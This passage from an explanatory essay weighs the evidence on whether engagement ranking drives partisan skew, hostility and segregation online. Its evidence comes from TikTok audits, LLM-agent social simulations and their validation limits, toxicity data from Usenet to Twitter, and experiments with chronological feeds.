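Videos attacking Democrats accounted for almost all of the imbalance. This does not fit a filter bubble, which would have hidden those videos from Democratic accounts. It also does not look like a uniform boost for Republicans, since videos praising them gained little.

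### Whether engagement explains the skew

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, a preprint by Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), tests whether engagement could explain the skew. One test compared TikTok's real recommendations with those of 48 simple rankers, which drew videos at random but favoured those with more likes, comments, shares, followers or some combination. In TikTok's real recommendations, the share of Republican videos was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of Democratic videos. None of the 48 rankers produced a gap nearly as large, and most leaned Democratic.

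The researchers also considered whether Democrats react to Republican videos more than Republicans react to Democratic ones, which would lead an algorithm that maximizes engagement to show Democrats more videos from the other side. The comments did not support this. Republican comments made up 13.4 percent of those on Democratic videos, and Democratic comments made up 10.3 percent of those on Republican videos, a difference that could be due to chance. Videos with more comments from opponents were more likely to reach accounts on the other side, as the engagement explanation predicts. After adjusting for this, Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to get a video from the other side.

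The last check estimated how strong a hidden measure would have to be to explain the whole gap. Republican videos led on likes, comments, plays and shares, and the best combination of these four explained 5.7 percent of the gap. A hidden measure could explain all of it only if Republican videos led on that measure 9.4 times as strongly as on the combination. The researchers argue that such a measure is unlikely to exist. But if Republican videos led by only 1 percent on the public measures, a modest 9.4 percent lead in watch time would be enough.

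The main gap in all these checks is watch time, which has its own term in the leaked formula. Watch time data is not public, so none of the 48 rankers could use it. The rankers also used totals across all users, whereas TikTok predicts how long a particular person will watch. People may keep watching an attack that annoys them without liking it or commenting. The checks are therefore evidence against the idea that TikTok's system follows public popularity, but much weaker evidence about the system in the leaked document.

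Reactions per view offer little support for the engagement explanation. Videos attacking a party had more views and likes than videos praising one, but likes per view were similar, and praise drew more comments per view. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) found that toxic and partisan videos consistently attracted more engagement among 51,680 political videos. As with share counts on other platforms, that engagement may partly reflect how often TikTok showed the videos.

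The classification may also exaggerate the Republican advantage. Ibrahim's team counted every anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned, even if it was a left-wing video attacking Joe Biden over the war in Gaza. In the preprint, Gaza and foreign policy were the two subjects on which more than half of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts were classified as Republican-aligned. The Democrats also held the presidency, so most complaints about the government were complaints about them. An audit of an election held under a Republican president could show whether the skew favors Republicans or whichever party is out of office.

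According to the published paper, the data cannot determine whether algorithmic rules, the supply of videos or something else produced the skew. One of its authors, Yasir Zaki, went further in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, describing differences "that can't be explained by differences in how people engage with the content". TikTok could check that claim by comparing how long Democrats and Republicans watch its exploration videos, which it shows to people without strong evidence that they will like them. The comparison would show what a ranker based on watch time should do.

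### Since the change of ownership

A 2024 American law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or have it shut down in the United States. In January 2026, a joint venture took control of the American business. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX hold 15 percent each and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, according to Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026).

The venture announced it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, note that ByteDance seems to have kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the venture on undisclosed terms. In late January, a spokesperson said retraining had not yet begun, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok*.

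Retraining changes the formula's predictions but can leave its weights unchanged. If American users spend more time on different videos than users elsewhere do, the feed could change noticeably while still maximizing the same quantity. The new owners could also change the weights or add hand-set rules without retraining.

Within days of the sale, users accused TikTok of suppressing videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. KIOS's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that eight academics examined view counts for more than 100,000 videos. Views of videos on these subjects fell almost to zero, but a data centre outage had affected videos of every kind, including recipes and Oscars coverage, and views then began to recover. The academics saw no sign of systematic political suppression.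 They had no data on users' feeds, and they could not rule out that TikTok had removed or hidden small numbers of posts. Their data come from the first days of the new ownership, when retraining had barely started, if at all.

An audit of the retrained feed would be harder to run than Ibrahim's was, because after 11 November 2024 TikTok detected automated accounts so effectively that his team had to stop collecting data. In October 2026, Politico reported that American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's teams, including on new features and moderation. According to Menow, the report contained no evidence of Chinese authorities controlling recommendations. Kommersant (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that a House committee has scheduled a public roundtable with TikTok for 15 December 2026, where members plan to ask about Chinese influence on the algorithm. The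 company had pulled out of an earlier session.

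## Hostility and segregation without engagement ranking

If ranking for engagement causes hostility and political segregation, both should be weaker where posts aren't ranked for engagement. Researchers can't test this by auditing X or TikTok, because everyone who posts there is already writing for a ranked feed. They have instead studied simulated platforms, discussion systems older than ranking, and networks that still show posts in chronological order.

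### Five hundred simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social network with 500 users, called agents. A large language model, GPT-4o-mini, made each agent's decisions based on a description of the person it represented. The descriptions drew on the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, and included age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow another agent.

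Three familiar patterns appeared in five runs. The agents mostly followed their own side. The E–I index (follows across groups minus follows within them, divided by the total) averaged −0.84, so about 92 of every 100 follows stayed within the group. Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient for followers was 0.83, where 0 means that everyone has the same number and a value near 1 means that one user has them all. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was 0.01 in one run.

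Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". According to the summary of Richter's August 2025 news item in *Science*, *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization*, echo chambers and extreme voices "always emerged" in tests with virtual users.

But the basic version of the platform did have a recommendation algorithm. Each agent saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five from strangers, and the platform favoured strangers' posts that had many reposts. This is a simple form of engagement ranking, and only one of the six changes Larooij and Törnberg then tried, the chronological feed, removed it.

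### What each change did

| Change | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic version) | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Clustering no weaker; partisan agents' advantage larger |
| Favour strangers' posts with few reposts | 132 | None measurable on clustering or partisan advantage |
| Favour posts by political opponents | 188 | Very little |
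| Favour posts that score high for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Clustering slightly weaker; partisan advantage much smaller; attention slightly more concentrated overall |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | Agents followed and reposted a little more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Very little |

The chronological version cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, although agents followed as many accounts on average as before. Ranking had therefore caused much of the concentration. Under ranking, a post with many reposts reached more strangers, some of whom reposted it and followed its author, and showing the newest posts first broke this feedback loop.

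Partisan clustering persisted because, in the simulation, it comes mainly from whom the agents choose to follow, and the order of strangers' posts hardly affects that choice. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts moved the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, the largest improvement from any change, but one of the five basic runs had also scored −0.74.

The increase in partisan agents' advantage under the chronological order is harder to interpret. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more against a neutral background. Alternatively, ranking may have made popularity depend more on early luck. Removing it would then let any real preference for partisan accounts produce a stronger correlation between partisanship and popularity, even if those accounts gained no followers.

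The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, but not how rudely the agents wrote. Its chronological version is evidence that segregation can arise without engagement ranking, but it did not test whether hostility can.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

The same two researchers set out the main objections in a review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). Language models often exaggerate stereotypes when they play a described person, so an agent told that it is a Republican may follow Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would. The models were also trained on scientific papers, including papers on echo chambers, and may reproduce a known finding instead of arriving at it independently. Either problem would exaggerate clustering on the unranked platform and make ranking look less responsible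 for it than it is. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns on the basic platform with two other models, but those models were probably trained on much of the same text.

Another fault biases simulations in the opposite direction. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, agents based on models trained to be helpful and harmless often drift toward consensus when they discuss politics. A simulation with this fault would make an unranked platform look calmer than it would be with human users, which would make ranking look more responsible for hostility.

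Small design choices can also change a simulation's results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or defect. Rewriting the agents' description from a paragraph into a bulleted list with the same meaning lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model and by about 1 point with another. In their simulation of an echo chamber with 100 agents, starting from a slightly more sorted network raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46 to 54 percent, and lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised it from 54 to 57 percent. Real platforms could also differ in their starting networks, so that effect limits where the result applies but doesn't discredit it.

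Comparisons with real people give mixed results. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, agents predicting Serbian participants' reactions to posts scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and they were biased toward positive reactions. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tried several ways of imitating X users in English and German and concluded that researchers should check a simulation against real behaviour in the setting they built it for.

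On the other side, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, reports a simulation of 13,835 agents that tested three ways of showing people more verified news. The team compared one of these, adding news to the feed, with a similar experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size after adjusting for the amount of news added. Agents may therefore be good enough to predict whether people click on news, but Larooij and Törnberg's result depends on whom people choose to follow over months, which is a different question.

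### Segregation in a model with simple rules

Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, used a simulation without a language model, which avoids the objections to language models. Its 2,000 agents each hold one of two fixed opinions and start at random in one of 20 communities. An agent repeatedly meets ten random members of its community. If too few of them share its opinion, it moves to another community, chosen at random.

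Suppose an agent leaves when no more than one of the ten agrees with it. In an evenly split community, the chance of this at any one meeting is (1 + 10)/2¹⁰, or about 1.1 percent. But communities do not stay exactly even. Where only 30 percent of members share an agent's opinion, its chance of leaving rises to about 15 percent, while a member of the 70 percent majority leaves about once in 7,000 meetings. Each departure makes the minority smaller and the next departure more likely. Within 50 rounds, the communities had almost completely separated, although every agent would stay if just two of the ten agreed with it.

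Törnberg then added a filter bubble by making some of the ten people an agent meets certain to agree with it, and segregation fell sharply. If two of the ten always agree, nobody meets the condition for leaving, so the communities stay mixed. In a setting like this, the engagement objective that Pariser blamed for hiding opposing views could keep people in groups where those views exist. In other models, where people cut ties with individuals instead of leaving groups, filter bubbles have increased segregation in some cases and reduced it in others.

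To check the assumption about leaving, Törnberg analysed comments from 2008 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit community whose views became more uniform. Of the users whose language was closest to the community's average, 13.5 percent stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20 percent of those furthest from it. But unusual language may reflect a different topic rather than a different opinion, and people stop posting for many reasons. Reddit also ranks posts, so the community is not an example of segregation without ranking.

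The model does suggest how segregation could have built up in the Facebook Groups of 2020, where most of the separation existed before ranking. By contrast, *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) compared several platforms and suggested that those built on social networks, with algorithms that take account of social feedback, may favour echo chambers. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the algorithm, because those platforms have both.

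### Toxic comments since 1989

Online hostility predates engagement ranking. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco et al., 2024) covers about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest come from Usenet, a system of discussion groups that predates the web and did not rank posts by predicted engagement. Google software rated how likely a reader was to find each comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the researchers counted comments rated above 0.6 as toxic. The table shows the results for discussions of news.

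| Platform | Period | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 19% |
| Reddit | 2018 | 9% |
| Telegram | 2018–2022 | 2% |
| Twitter | 2020–2022 | 7% |

People arguing about news on Usenet were about as rude as people on Twitter decades later. Voat, a lightly moderated site similar to Reddit, was the outlier. In almost every dataset, longer threads were more toxic. Threads also tended to be more toxic when their participants' political leanings were more varied, and toxicity peaked when comments came fastest. Toxicity did not drive people away from a conversation, and the most toxic comments did not get more likes.

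These results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that hostile discussion online requires an engagement ranker. They provide much less evidence about how much hostility a ranker adds, because Avalle's team counted what people wrote, not what others saw. Their method would miss the extra toxicity that the French audit found in Twitter's ranked feed.

Because longer threads tend to be more toxic, a ranker can show readers more hostility even if nobody writes anything different. In an invented example, 90 of 100 threads are short, with 4 percent toxic comments, and 10 are long, with 9 percent. A reader who opens threads at random finds 4.5 percent of comments toxic on average. If a ranker that rewards comments fills half the feed with long threads, the average rises to 6.5 percent.

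Moderation also hides part of any difference. Facebook and YouTube ban and remove hate speech, while Avalle and colleagues describe Usenet as unmoderated. If people wrote more toxic comments on the ranked platforms and moderators deleted many of them, the totals could still be similar. Both problems make ranking look less responsible. A comparison within one platform would be better, and the team's Twitter comments on vaccines, from 2010 to 2023, span the introduction of ranking in 2016. But the paper gives only one figure for the whole period, 8 percent, and the pandemic would complicate any before-and-after comparison.

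### Networks that stay chronological

Telegram channels show messages in chronological order, but this did not guarantee calm discussion. In Avalle's data, the channels' toxicity ranged from 2 percent for news to 12 percent for conspiracy theories. The news channels have Italian names, while most of the conspiracy channels belong to American and British political figures and groups, so the gap may reflect language as well as subject.

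Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, orders all its feeds by time except one for exploring new posts. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports interviews with 11 users. Eight liked the chronological order, mainly because they could see how it worked, while others missed having the most relevant posts at the top.

The interviews covered satisfaction and did not measure hostility or segregation. Even if a study found Mastodon calm, people who choose a network without ranking may be the ones who dislike arguments, which would make ranking look more harmful than it is. Better field evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign users of larger platforms to different feeds. In 2020, Facebook users assigned a chronological feed still got 48 percent of their posts from like-minded sources.

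### What posters learn from likes

Such comparisons can miss part of ranking's effect. If ranking has led people to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in the chronological feed.

In a 2021 study of Twitter users, William Brady and three colleagues found that people whose outraged posts drew more likes and shares became more likely to express outrage later. People also adjusted to how much outrage was normal in their own network, and likes mattered less where outrage was common. *From toxicity to conformity* examines similar adaptation to group norms in Telegram communities.

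Both kinds of learning can happen without a ranker, because a chronological feed also has likes and norms. But a ranker can increase the reward for outrage. Suppose a user's 200 followers see every post in a chronological feed, and 2 percent like a calm post while 3 percent like an outraged one. The calm post gets 4 likes and the outraged one gets 6. If a ranker shows the calm post to 150 people and the outraged one to 600, and the same percentages like them, the calm post gets 3 likes and the outraged one gets 18.

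Experiments on readers barely test whether the reward of a wider audience changes what people post. In one experiment, the engagement feed on Bluesky did not detectably change participants' posts, and in another, hiding toxic posts led people to write less toxic ones. Both experiments changed what participants saw, which can teach them a norm, but did not change how many people saw their posts. To test the reward, a company would have to vary how widely it distributes the posts of randomly chosen authors.

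The political parties that complained to Facebook after its 2018 change said that the new rewards had influenced what they posted. More recent evidence is indirect. In August 2026, Bier claimed that X had cut ragebait tenfold by giving more weight to replies between friends, but this could mean either that authors wrote less of it or that X showed less of it. Adapting to rewards may also become easier. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* warns that anyone able to run thousands of agents could use them to craft posts that people will like, even though each agent predicts poorly.

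### How far a chronological baseline can mislead

Experiments that switch users to a chronological feed could miss much of ranking's effect. Suppose that 10 of every 100 available posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking. Authors then adapt to ranking, and the number rises to 15. The ranked feed shows 20 hostile posts per 100 and the chronological feed shows 15, so the experiment measures an effect of 5 when the full effect is 10. People also follow new accounts through ranked feeds, as Gauthier's experiment on X recorded, and those follows cause the same kind of underestimate.

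The correction can also overstate the algorithm's effect. If the rise from 10 to 15 came from a bitter election, the experiment's estimate of 5 is the full effect. Comparing a platform before and after it introduced ranking would then count the election's share of the change as part of the algorithm's effect.

Simulations do not have this problem, since agents on a simulated chronological platform have never used a ranked one. Larooij and Törnberg's agents still sorted themselves by party on such a platform. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports similar clustering among agents who chose their own contacts, whereas on random or fixed networks one camp's opinions came to dominate. But these agents also have prior habits, because the language models behind them were trained on internet text, much of it written after platforms had begun to rank their feeds.
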